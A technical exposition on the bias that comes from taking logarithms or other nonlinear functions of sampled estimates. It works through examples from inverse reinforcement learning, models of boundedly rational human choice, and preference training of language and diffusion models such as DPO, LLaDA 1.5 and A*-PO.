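In the example, fitting this formula gives exactly 2, even with a single uniform sample per demonstration. The formula gives the exact probability of picking out the expert's behaviour from a set that also contains the baseline samples, so the program takes the logarithm of a quantity with no sampling error. The sampled likelihood looks almost the same, but it estimates the probability of the expert's behaviour among everything the person could have done. When $K = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry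 formula. Using few baseline samples makes the fit noisier, because picking the expert's behaviour out of a small set reveals less about the reward, but more demonstrations reduce that noise.

### Adapting the proposal

A uniform proposal wastes most of its samples on behaviours that people rarely choose. Let $q$ be the probability that the proposal draws the favoured behaviour, with the other nine equally likely. The shift formula becomes

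$$\theta_M - \theta^* \approx \frac{p - q}{q(1-q)\,M}$$

The shift is $3.9/M$ at $q = 0.1$, as found above. It falls to $0.7/M$ at $q = 0.3$ and to zero at $q = 0.45$. At $q = 0.8$ the proposal draws the favoured behaviour too often, so the shift is $-2.2/M$ and the fitted reward is too low. In general, the fitted reward is too high for behaviours that the proposal produces less often than people do, and too low for those it produces more often.

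This is why guided cost learning keeps retraining its proposal. The ideal proposal samples each behaviour with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. All the weights are then equal, so every batch gives the exact normalizer and even one sample gives an unbiased gradient. A real policy only approximates this proposal, and it always lags behind a reward that is still changing. *BC-IRL* (2023) notes that the estimated normalizer then depends on the current policy. A badly trained policy therefore makes the learned reward worse, as well as the robot's behaviour.

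The randomness bonus in step 5 matters for the same reason. Without it, the policy would learn to repeat the single best behaviour and stop sampling the alternatives. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. Without the bonus, the learned behaviour had about the right average but no variation.

They also ran the test without the importance weights, which some earlier methods had dropped. The average was again about right, but the behaviour varied far too much. With the weights, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 231 when the density of the demonstrations was known and 273 when it was estimated. Both figures are totals over 100 time steps, so estimating the density added only about 0.4 per step in this simple task.

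The ten behaviours show why an adapted proposal needs the weights. If the proposal already picks the favoured behaviour 45% of the time and the program ignores the weights, the samples match the demonstrations when $\theta = 0$. The fit would then give $\theta = 0$, meaning the person has no preference, however many samples were drawn. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, nevertheless set all the weights to one for numerical stability when they inferred a reward from the activity of 406 Twitter users. Weights that vary over many orders of magnitude are difficult to work with, but removing them replaces an error that shrinks as $M$ grows with one that does not.

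### Learning the normalizer as a parameter

A third remedy avoids estimating the normalizer in each batch. Generative adversarial networks train a generator to produce realistic data and a discriminator to distinguish its output from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues apply this to demonstrations. The discriminator sees a behaviour and gives the probability that a person produced it:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

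Here the program adjusts $Z$ as a parameter along with the reward. The loss is the average of $-\log D$ over demonstrations and $-\log(1-D)$ over the proposal's samples. Each term depends on one behaviour and contains no inner average, so small batches make the loss noisier without biasing it.

The paper proves that the best value of $Z$ equals the importance-sampling estimate of the normalizer under an equal mixture of demonstrations and proposal samples. At that value, the gradient for the reward is the same as in guided cost learning. The proof uses exact averages, and with small batches the two methods differ. Guided cost learning makes a new estimate of $Z$ from each batch and takes its logarithm, whereas the discriminator's estimate combines information from the whole of training.

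In the example, the discriminator should give a probability of $0.45/(0.45 + 0.1)$, or 82%, that a person produced the favoured behaviour, and $0.061/(0.061 + 0.1)$, or 38%, for each of the others. Solving these two equations gives $\theta = 2$ and $Z = 16.39$, regardless of the batch size.

The adversarial form still needs a good proposal. If the proposal almost never produces what people do, the discriminator can separate the two perfectly and learns little about the size of the reward. Training can also be unstable. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the guided-cost-learning estimate to a language model's reasoning, with four samples per problem. They saw such instability in early tests and reduced it by treating the model's own correct solutions as additional expert data.

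Some methods leave out the normalizer. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) formulates maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a minimax problem. The reward is trained to widen the gap between the expert's expected reward and the policy's, while the policy is trained to narrow it and stay random. The reward's objective is a difference of two plain averages, so it has no nested bias.

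*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same kind of objective starting from guided cost learning. It uses a reversed form of Jensen's inequality, which limits how far the logarithm of an average can exceed the average of the logarithms. The method can then replace $\log \hat Z$ with the average reward of the samples, up to a constant, and it needs only one sample per demonstration.

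The simpler objective depends even more on the proposal. With a fixed uniform proposal, its slope in the example is $0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35$ at every value of $\theta$, so the fitted reward grows without limit however many samples the program draws. Updating the proposal stops the growth, because the slope is zero once the policy picks the favoured behaviour as often as people do. If the policy is also the best one for the current reward, $\theta$ is then 2. The accuracy of the reward therefore depends on how well the policy has been trained, and extra samples cannot make up for a poor policy.

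### What experiments show about the number of samples

The clearest evidence on sample counts comes from *Guided Cost Learning*, in which Finn and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that draw all their samples from a fixed proposal. The simulated tasks were steering around obstacles, reaching with a jointed arm and inserting a peg into a hole. Giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not improve their results.

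This is consistent with a bias that shrinks as $1/M$, because that formula applies only once the samples include the behaviours that matter. If a random controller inserts a peg once in a million attempts, going from 50 samples to 100 makes almost no difference. The experiment measured the robot's task performance and did not compare the learned reward with the true one, so it cannot confirm that the learned reward was too high.

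The team also tested the methods on a real robot, with similar numbers of samples for each. On the task of placing a dish in a rack, guided cost learning succeeded every time with 90 samples, while the earlier method never succeeded with 100. On pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 85% of the time and the earlier method 10%. These results are for the policy trained alongside the reward. When the team trained a new policy from the learned reward alone, dish placement still worked every time, but pouring fell to 34%. They attribute the drop to the reward explaining the demonstrations only locally, which is a plausible result of estimating the normalizer from samples close to the demonstrations.

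More recent work also suggests that where the samples fall matters more than how many there are. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, observe that a finite sample set always omits some behaviours, which a learned reward may make more probable than the demonstration. Their method finds the best behaviour under the current reward, adds it to the normalizer alongside the demonstration, and refits. If the current reward wrongly favours driving an arm through an obstacle, the next sample is that motion, and refitting corrects the error.

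They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach around four boxes to a target. The table gives the cost of the resulting movement under the true cost function, in units of 10,000. The best possible cost was 7.6.

| Method | Samples | Cost of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed samples near the demonstration | 20 | 322.7 (did not reach the target) |
| Samples near the demonstration, plus new ones each round | 55 | 8.9 |
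| New method of Mehrdad and colleagues | 14 | 8.6 |

The method with the fewest samples did best. But the three methods also differ in how they choose step sizes and weight the samples, so the table does not isolate the effect of the sampling. The new samples come from an optimizer, and nobody knows the probability of drawing them. Their sum is not an unbiased estimate of the normalizer, so the $1/M$ formula does not apply.

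Ghanem and colleagues compared their method with guided cost learning on standard control tasks, giving every method the same type of policy. They averaged the reward over all training episodes, with the expert's reward set to 1, and repeated each experiment 12 times. On balancing a pole, their method scored 0.99 and guided cost learning scored 0.92. On driving a car up a hill, their method scored 0.68 and guided cost learning scored 0.25.

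The advantage probably comes from updating after every observation and adapting the step size to the curvature of the loss, not from the missing logarithm. Maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning also lacks the logarithm, and it scored 0.94 and 0.25 in the same comparison, almost the same as guided cost learning. An average over all episodes also favors methods that learn quickly, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the final reward is.

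## Modelling a person who plans or decides under uncertainty

The demonstration models above score a behaviour by the reward it earned. But people choose before they know the outcome. For example, a driver who takes the motorway and gets stuck in a traffic jam did not want the jam. A more realistic choice model scores each action by its expected return, the average total reward that could follow from it. A program usually has to estimate this average by simulating futures.

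### Simulated futures

Suppose action A returns one point more than action B on average, and the return from each action varies between futures with a standard deviation of 2. With exact expected returns, the Boltzmann formula gives A a probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the program averages $M$ simulated futures per action, the estimated difference has a variance of $8/M$. With four futures per action, B has the higher estimated return 24% of the time, and the average predicted probability of A falls to 0.68.

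| Futures per action | Average predicted probability of A | Fitted reward scale (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Exact | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that people choose based on exact expected returns, that simulation errors are normally distributed, and that the program runs new simulations for each of a very large number of choices. Fitting shrinks the rewards instead of enlarging them to offset the flattened predictions, because the noise grows with the rewards, as in the first version of the delivery-robot example.

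### The value of a later choice

Planning ahead introduces a second error. A junction is worth as much as the best road out of it, so the program takes the largest of several estimates. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality this estimate is too high on average. Suppose two roads are both worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, as with four futures above. The larger estimate then averages 0.56 instead of 0, because the program tends to pick the road whose simulations happened to go well.

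Using sixteen futures per road instead of four only halves this error, to 0.28. The error shrinks more slowly than $1/M$ because the maximum has a corner where the two roads tie. If one road is better by one point, the error is 0.20 with four futures per road and 0.03 with sixteen.

The error affects the learned reward. Suppose people choose the junction half the time and otherwise take a direct road whose value is known to be 0. The program overestimates the junction's value, so it can match these choices only by penalizing the junction by roughly half a point. A robot trained on that reward would avoid routes that keep its options open.

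These errors add up in longer plans. Suppose a trip has five junctions in a row, each with two equally good roads to the next. A program that works backwards from the destination adds 0.56 at every junction and overstates the value of the trip by 2.8.

Rainforth and colleagues prove a bound for repeated nesting that has the same additive form. For smooth functions, each layer contributes at most its curvature times its variance, divided by twice its number of samples. The slopes of the layers outside it multiply this contribution, so discounting later rewards shrinks errors from steps far in the future. The hard maximum is not smooth enough for this version of the bound, but softened versions are. Ghosal and colleagues use one to model demonstrations, with each step's value including the softened value of the next.

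### Reasoning about other people

Some choices depend on what the person thinks somebody else wants or knows. Researchers often model these choices with probabilistic programs, which draw random values and then condition on evidence. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) gives the example of a poker player who decides whether to bet by simulating her opponent's response, while the simulated opponent tries to infer her cards from the bet.

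The opponent's inference requires a normalizer, the total probability of the evidence, which the program has to estimate separately for each situation it simulates. The program then divides by this estimate, and because $1/x$ is convex, the result is too large on average. For example, if the true normalizer is 0.5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average of $1/x$ is 3.125 instead of the correct $1/0.5 = 2$.

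Rainforth tested a small nested model in Anglican, a probabilistic programming language, against a reference calculation with 5 million outer samples and 1,000 inner samples per outer sample. Anglican's answer was clearly wrong and was close to the result of ignoring the inner evidence. By default, Anglican used only two inner samples, however long the outer program ran. In the poker example, an error like this would produce a modelled opponent who learns almost nothing from a bet.

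A fixed number of inner samples is enough if the outer program only multiplies by an unbiased estimate of the inner probability, because the estimate then enters linearly. Otherwise, Rainforth proposes giving later outer samples more inner samples, about $\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th, so that the program never has to return to earlier samples. With one layer of nesting and the same total number of draws, the variance is eventually about 24% lower than with a constant number of inner samples, and the bias is at most 1.75 times as large. In the small model, this method's output was indistinguishable from the reference.

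### When the person does the sampling

So far the noise has come from the program, but people may also decide by sampling. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out that people often seem to decide from one or a few samples from their beliefs, instead of using the whole belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the left-hand queue is faster. If they used the whole belief, they would always join that queue and be right 70% of the time. If they imagined one outcome and acted on it, they would join that queue 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues argue that deciding from very few samples can still be optimal, since sampling takes time.

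Experiments in which people choose repeatedly and learn from the results provide further evidence. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* compares models that draw a random sample of past experiences with models that use a weighted average of past payoffs. The sampling models better predicted both overall choice rates and individual decisions.

Small samples often miss rare outcomes. Suppose a shortcut gains one point 95% of the time and otherwise causes an accident with a 30-point penalty, for an average loss of 0.55 points. Four samples miss the accident 81% of the time, so a person who relies on them usually takes the shortcut. A model that assumes exact planning would have to infer a penalty below 19 points, because the shortcut would lose points on average with any larger one.

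Mental samples may not be plain random draws, though. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that it may be rational, given limited time, for extreme events to come to mind easily. If people oversample accidents, a model that ignores this would overestimate how much they dislike accidents.

Deciding from only a few samples also changes the inferred reward scale. Suppose a person imagines four futures for each of two actions, A and B, averages the rewards for each action, and makes a Boltzmann choice between the averages. They choose A 68% of the time. The table shows the scale each model would fit to a very large number of these choices when the true scale is 1.

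| How people decide | What the choice model assumes | Fitted reward scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns | Exact returns | 1.00 |
| Exact returns | Four imagined futures | 2.2 |
| Four imagined futures | Exact returns | 0.73 |
| Four imagined futures | Four imagined futures | 1.00 |

In the last row, four is the number of futures the person imagined, so it should stay fixed. The program does not know which four they were, so it has to average the choice probability over many possible sets of four before taking the logarithm. $M$ is now the number of sets, and too few sets cause nested bias again. Simulating one set of four per choice would not be enough, even though it matches the person's count, because the fitted scale would be 0.24.

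A model that assumes exact planning can partly compensate for this by fitting the rationality coefficient. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it from 20 answers, five for each of four known rewards. In simulations, this worked about as well as knowing the true coefficient, and they report that it also helps when people have systematic biases. But for a person who plans with only a few samples, the best coefficient depends on the task. If returns had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the same person would choose A 62% of the time, and the fitted scale would be 0.48 instead of 0.73. A learner that used one coefficient for both tasks would underestimate how much the person cares about the rewards in the task with more variable returns.

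Another option is to infer planning effort together with the reward, as Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) do in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Their model measures effort in steps of reasoning, not random samples. A 20-step search also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps, so the program can average exactly over all possible effort levels.

The first test used simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Conditions were ideal because the same model had generated the data.

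The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, with players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a rival model that varied how players explore. The inferred effort rose with players' ratings and with the time they had. In a game where people describe colours, the model identified the intended colour slightly more often than a Boltzmann model when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%), but less often when they grouped rounds by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%). The colour model also uses sampling to estimate its normalizer, because nobody can list every possible description.

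Two models can predict behaviour almost equally well and still imply very different rewards. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes optimal planning assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

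### Paying for information

The October 2026 paper *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models*, by Ruolei Zhu, uses simulation to fit a model in which people choose how much to find out before they decide. Each option has a payoff $v_j$, part of which the person knows (such as the timetable) and part of which is uncertain (such as today's delay). Information costs $\lambda$ per unit. The probability of choosing option $j$ is

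$$P_j = \frac{P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k P_k^0\, e^{v_k/\lambda}}$$

Here $P_j^0$ is how often the person would choose $j$, averaged over everything they think might happen. Suppose a traveller takes the car 80% of the time and the train 20% on average, and $\lambda = 1$. On a day when the train is one point better, they take the train 40% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same averages, they would take it 65% of the time.

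The averages and the daily choices depend on each other, so the program has to solve for them together. This is the inner problem. For each person, it finds the averages that maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}\Big]$$

The solution can set some averages to zero, which means that the person never chooses those options.

The program uses three sets of draws for each person. In the main simulations, 800 draws of what might happen approximate the expectation in the inner problem, 30 draws represent tastes that the person knows but the researcher does not, and 400 represent payoff shocks that the researcher does not observe. The program solves the inner problem once per taste draw, averages the choice probability over all 12,000 pairs of tastes and shocks, and takes the logarithm of that average. With 200 people, evaluating the log-likelihood once requires solving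 the inner problem 6,000 times.

The final logarithm makes the log-likelihood too low. The inner problem also maximizes a sampled average, so it overstates how well the person could do, as in the junction example. This overstatement could raise or lower the choice probabilities. Existing theory on how fast the number of draws must grow covers the taste and shock draws but not those in the inner problem. Zhu therefore assumes that the overall simulation error vanishes fast enough, and tests the method on artificial data.

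The test used 1,000 artificial datasets for each sample size, with three options and four coefficients. Two coefficients applied to the known part of the payoff and two to the uncertain part, and all four had a true value of 0.5.

| Coefficient | Average error, 50 people | Average error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Coverage of 95% intervals, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
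| Known, varies by option | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.080 | 95% |
| Known, varies by person | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.091 | 93% |
| Uncertain, varies by option | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.214 | 95% |
| Uncertain, varies by person | −0.080 | −0.013 | 0.271 | 93% |

The number of draws per person was the same for every sample size, so nested bias should not shrink as people are added. But the average errors did shrink, and for the two known-payoff coefficients they roughly halved between 100 and 200 people, as ordinary small-sample bias does. Extrapolating that pattern to a very large sample leaves errors of 0.002 and −0.007, both within random error of zero, so nested bias was probably small with this many draws.

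The lower coverage is not evidence of nested bias either. For the two coefficients with 93% coverage, the average standard error was 7% to 8% smaller than the actual spread of the estimates, which is enough to explain the shortfall. In 50 of the datasets with 200 people, doubling any one of the three numbers of draws changed the median standard error by less than 1%.

A second experiment used the ModeCanada data on 2,769 people travelling between cities in the Montreal–Toronto corridor by car, train or plane. The prices, travel times and incomes are real, but Zhu added random delays to each trip and generated the choices from the inattention model, so that the true coefficients were known. The inattention model had an advantage because it was given the true cost of information and the true distribution of delays. The other models assumed either that travellers know nothing about the day's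 delays or that they know them exactly.

The true coefficient for an unexpected 100-minute delay to the train or plane was −4.44. The inattention model estimated −4.36, and the perfect-information model −2.16. Travellers responded weakly to delays because they often had not found out about them, but the perfect-information model treats this as indifference. For 100 minutes of scheduled time outside the vehicle, where the true coefficient was also −4.44, the perfect-information model estimated −4.23. A planner who relied on its estimates would therefore accept too many delays in exchange for shorter scheduled waits. Across all twelve coefficients, each model was closer to the truth on six.

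The inattention model also better predicted how much the train's share would rise if its in-vehicle time fell by 40%. The true rise is 8.7 percentage points. The inattention model predicted 9.0, the perfect-information model 10.1 and the no-information model 11.4.

The log-likelihood did not reliably favour the correct model. The average per traveller was −0.6029 for the inattention model and −0.6035 for the perfect-information model. Zhu then kept the fitted coefficients and re-evaluated the inattention model with ten new sets of draws. It beat the perfect-information model with only one of the ten sets, and its average fell to −0.6056, which lowered the log-likelihood of the whole sample by almost 8 points. This is probably the optimisation bias that Bastin and Cirillo describe, in which the coefficients adapt to the random numbers used to fit them.

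## Language models trained on estimated likelihoods and normalizers

Diffusion language models generate words in no fixed order and cannot compute the exact probability of an answer, so training them on human comparisons requires estimating that probability from inner samples. Some newer training methods also require sampling, even for ordinary language models, because they need a normalizer over every answer the model could give. In both cases, training applies a nonlinear function to the sampled estimate.

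### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of answers without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the usual aim of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference (it is not the rationality coefficient of earlier sections). For a reward $r$, the best model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

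$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the answers the reference model might give. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. If $h(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

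$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.069 and −0.069, so the gap is 0.139 whatever the normalizer is, and the model gives the human choice a probability of 53%. For that probability to be 73%, the gap must be 1, so the likelihood ratio for the preferred answer must be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the ratio for the rejected one. A long answer can reach such a ratio through small changes in the probabilities of many words.

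### Likelihoods that need sampling

To score an answer with a masked diffusion model, a program blanks out a random share $t$ of its word fragments, adds up the log probabilities the model gives the missing fragments, and divides by $t$. If it blanks 25 of 100 fragments and the log probabilities add up to −20, the result is −80. If it blanks 80 fragments and they add up to −90, the result is −112.5. The average result over all random blankings is the evidence lower bound, which is never above the true log-likelihood.

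The bound may lie below the true log-likelihood, and extra samples don't shrink this gap. Zhu and colleagues, who trained the diffusion model LLaDA 1.5 with DPO, cite earlier work showing that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model. A second error, from averaging only a few blankings, causes nested bias.

DPO needs four bounds per pair, one for each answer under the trained model and under the reference. Noise in the score $\hat s$ that combines them makes the log-likelihood too low, as explained earlier. Zhu and colleagues separate this bias from two sources of variance, the choice of training pairs and the random blanking. Larger batches reduce both kinds of variance but not the bias.

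The curvature limit on the bias, $v/8$, is tighter than Zhu and colleagues' standard-deviation bound when the score variance $v$ is below 64. They also prove that the variance due to blanking is at most $4v$. All these limits shrink as $v$ falls, so Zhu and colleagues concentrate on reducing it.

### How LLaDA 1.5 reduces the variance

The simplest technique is to use more samples. Training with the default of eight samples per bound takes about eight times as much compute as training with one, but Zhu and colleagues report that the total is less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training.

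They also choose how to divide the samples. A program can draw many masking levels (the share of the answer to blank out) or draw several blankings at the same level. With $n_t$ levels and $n_y$ blankings at each, the variance of a bound is

$$\frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_y}{n_t\, n_y}$$

where $V_t$ comes from the choice of level and $V_y$ from the choice of which fragments to blank. For a fixed total $n_t n_y$, the second term stays the same while the first falls as $n_t$ rises. The best division is therefore one blanking at each of as many levels as possible.

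Finally, the estimates for the trained model and the reference use the same blanked versions of each answer. If the blanks happen to remove the hardest words, both estimates fall, and most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, although it is usually called common random numbers. None of the techniques biases the score itself.

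They trained LLaDA 8B Instruct, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. The pairs only partly reflect human judgement, because the team used a reward model to select high-quality data and replaced some responses with output from other language models. The table shows the results of varying the sampling. Before this training, the model scored 78.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 49.4 on HumanEval (programming tasks) and 10.0 on Arena-Hard (alignment with human preferences).

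| Masking levels × blankings per level | Shared draws | Score variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

The variance formula fits most of these figures. Solving it for the 4 × 1 and 1 × 4 rows gives $V_t = 6.8$ and $V_y = 2.0$, so the masking level accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. With these values, the formula predicts a variance of 1.1 for eight levels and 3.9 for the 2 × 2 design, close to the measured 1.0 and 4.7. It predicts 8.8 for a single sample, far below the measured 44.0. A few extreme pairs may have inflated that measurement.

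Without shared draws, the score variance rose about a thousandfold. If the two models' estimates have equal variances, this implies that their correlation is about 0.999 when they share draws. Yet GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points and HumanEval by 4.2, while Arena-Hard rose by 1.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate draws may expose the model to more varied data.

The form of the gradient offers another explanation. Each pair pushes the likelihood of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-\hat s)$. Noise with a standard deviation of 47 makes this weight close to 0 or 1 almost at random, but never negative. Training can no longer concentrate on the pairs the model gets wrong, but each pair still pushes in roughly the right direction. A model could therefore have a badly distorted reward scale and still do well on benchmarks.

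Shared draws also change the kind of noise. The trained model and the reference are identical at the start of training, so with shared draws the estimated score is exactly 0, and noise appears and grows only as the trained model moves away from the reference. In the delivery-robot example, noise that grew with the reward shrank the fitted reward scale, and noise of a fixed size inflated it. Separate draws add noise from the start, so they could shift the scale in the opposite direction from shared draws.

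Zhu and colleagues call the bias "difficult to measure in practice" and illustrate it with a toy example instead of measuring it during training. By the curvature limit, the bias during training was at most 5.5 per comparison with one sample and 0.125 with eight. It was probably much smaller. With eight samples, the loss had a variance of only 0.0026, whereas a score variance of 1.0 would give a loss variance of about 0.25 if the scores were near zero. Most pairs were therefore probably on a flatter part of the curve, where noise causes less bias.

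The benchmark results do not isolate the effect of bias. More samples reduce bias and variance together, and they also train the model on more blanked versions of each answer. The rise in GSM8K score from 80.1 to 83.3 could come from any of these changes. A direct test would recompute one trained model's loss on the same pairs with many more blankings.

### Later methods for diffusion models

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELBO-KTO, which learns from single answers that people have marked good or bad instead of from pairs. It needs two bounds per answer, so each example takes about half the computation of a DPO pair. But without a second answer to the same prompt, the normalizer doesn't cancel.

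Jindal and colleagues build on Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which compares each answer's log-ratio with a reference point, the average log-ratio over the model's own answers to that prompt. Estimating this average for a diffusion model would take a lot of computation, so they use the average over the current training batch instead. They prove that, among baselines shared by the whole batch, the batch average minimizes the variance of the centred scores.

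The loss applies the logistic function without a logarithm, so the bias has no fixed direction. Noise pulls the function's average output towards 0.5, so the loss is on average too high for answers the model already classifies correctly and too low for those it gets wrong. Jindal and colleagues show that the size of this bias is at most $\beta/4$ times the average standard deviation of the centred score, multiplied by the larger of the weights for good and bad answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, weights of 1 and a variance of 1, the bias is at most 0.025 in a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

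Their bound on the gradient's bias has a second part, which comes from noise in the gradient of each bound. The same blankings determine both an answer's weight and the direction in which it pushes the model, so errors in the two can be correlated. An AI judge preferred the trained model to LLaDA 8B Instruct 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. These win rates show that the method works, but they don't measure how much bias remained.

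Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, aim to reduce the largest source of variance. They measured the model's loss on 1,000 texts and found that most of the variance came from choosing the masking level at random, in line with the three-quarters estimated above for LLaDA 1.5. They also found that the loss rises smoothly with the masking level, in much the same way for every text. A few well-chosen fixed levels can therefore replace the random ones, because they are enough to approximate the area under a smooth curve.

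For example, the area under $t^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Averaging $t^2$ at two random points gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.21. Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for choosing points, uses about 0.211 and 0.789, whose squares average exactly 1/3. For more complicated curves, some error remains no matter how often the program repeats the calculation at the same points. In tests against a 1,024-sample reference value, fixed levels had lower error and variance than random ones, and two or three levels gave most of the benefit. The method still chooses at random which fragments to blank.

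Rojas and colleagues use these estimates in reinforcement learning for mathematics, planning and coding. Their method uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, so it exponentiates the estimated bound. If the true ratio is 1 and its estimated logarithm is off by 0.5 in either direction, the estimated ratio is 1.65 or 0.61, which averages 1.13.

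The method also clips the ratio to limit each update. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the ratio for an above-average answer is capped at 1.2, which lowers its average to 0.90. For a below-average answer with an advantage of −1, the objective averages −1.22 instead of −1. The clipped objective is therefore too low in both cases, although the unclipped ratio would suggest an upward bias for above-average answers.

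Rojas and colleagues compare their method with diffu-GRPO, which avoids sampling by predicting every fragment from a fully blank answer in one step. This is fast, but it does not account for how the fragments depend on each other, and extra samples would not remove the resulting error. Their method did better than diffu-GRPO on most benchmarks.

### Losses that need the normalizer

DPO can ignore the normalizer $Z(x)$ because it compares two answers to the same prompt. When a single answer has a numerical reward, the model can instead be trained to match the formula for the best policy directly, but this requires the value of $Z(x)$.

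*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, A\*-PO. In its first stage, the reference model answers each prompt several times, and the program uses the rewards to estimate

$$V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The value of the prompt, $V^*$, is the best achievable reward after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference. In the second stage, the current model answers the prompt, and the program uses least squares to fit $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio to $r - V^*$, the answer's advantage over the prompt's value. The estimate of $V^*$ is too low on average because it takes the logarithm of an inner average.

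The coefficient $\beta$ acts as a temperature that controls how much the bias matters. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), which adapts A\*-PO to answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model, notes that as $\beta$ becomes very large, the estimated value approaches the average reward in the sample, which is unbiased. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the estimate approaches the highest reward in the sample, which is usually too low because a small sample often misses the best answers.

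### One prompt, 24 samples

Suppose a reference model solves a mathematics problem 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a temperature of $\beta = 0.1$, a correct answer contributes $e^{10} = 22{,}026$ to the average and a wrong one contributes 1. The exact normalizer is

$$Z = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 22{,}026 = 1{,}102, \qquad \log Z = 7.0$$

The program estimates it from 24 answers.

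| Correct answers among 24 | Probability | Estimated log-normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 22% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9% | 7.9 |
| 4 or more | 3% | 8.2 or more |

The log-normalizer estimate averages about 5.1, which is 1.9 below the true value, but no batch gives an estimate near 5.1. Batches with at least one correct answer average 7.2, slightly above the true value. The downward bias comes entirely from the 29% of batches with no correct answer, where the estimate is what it would be if the problem offered no reward. A batch would need 90 samples to bring the chance of having no correct answer below 1%.

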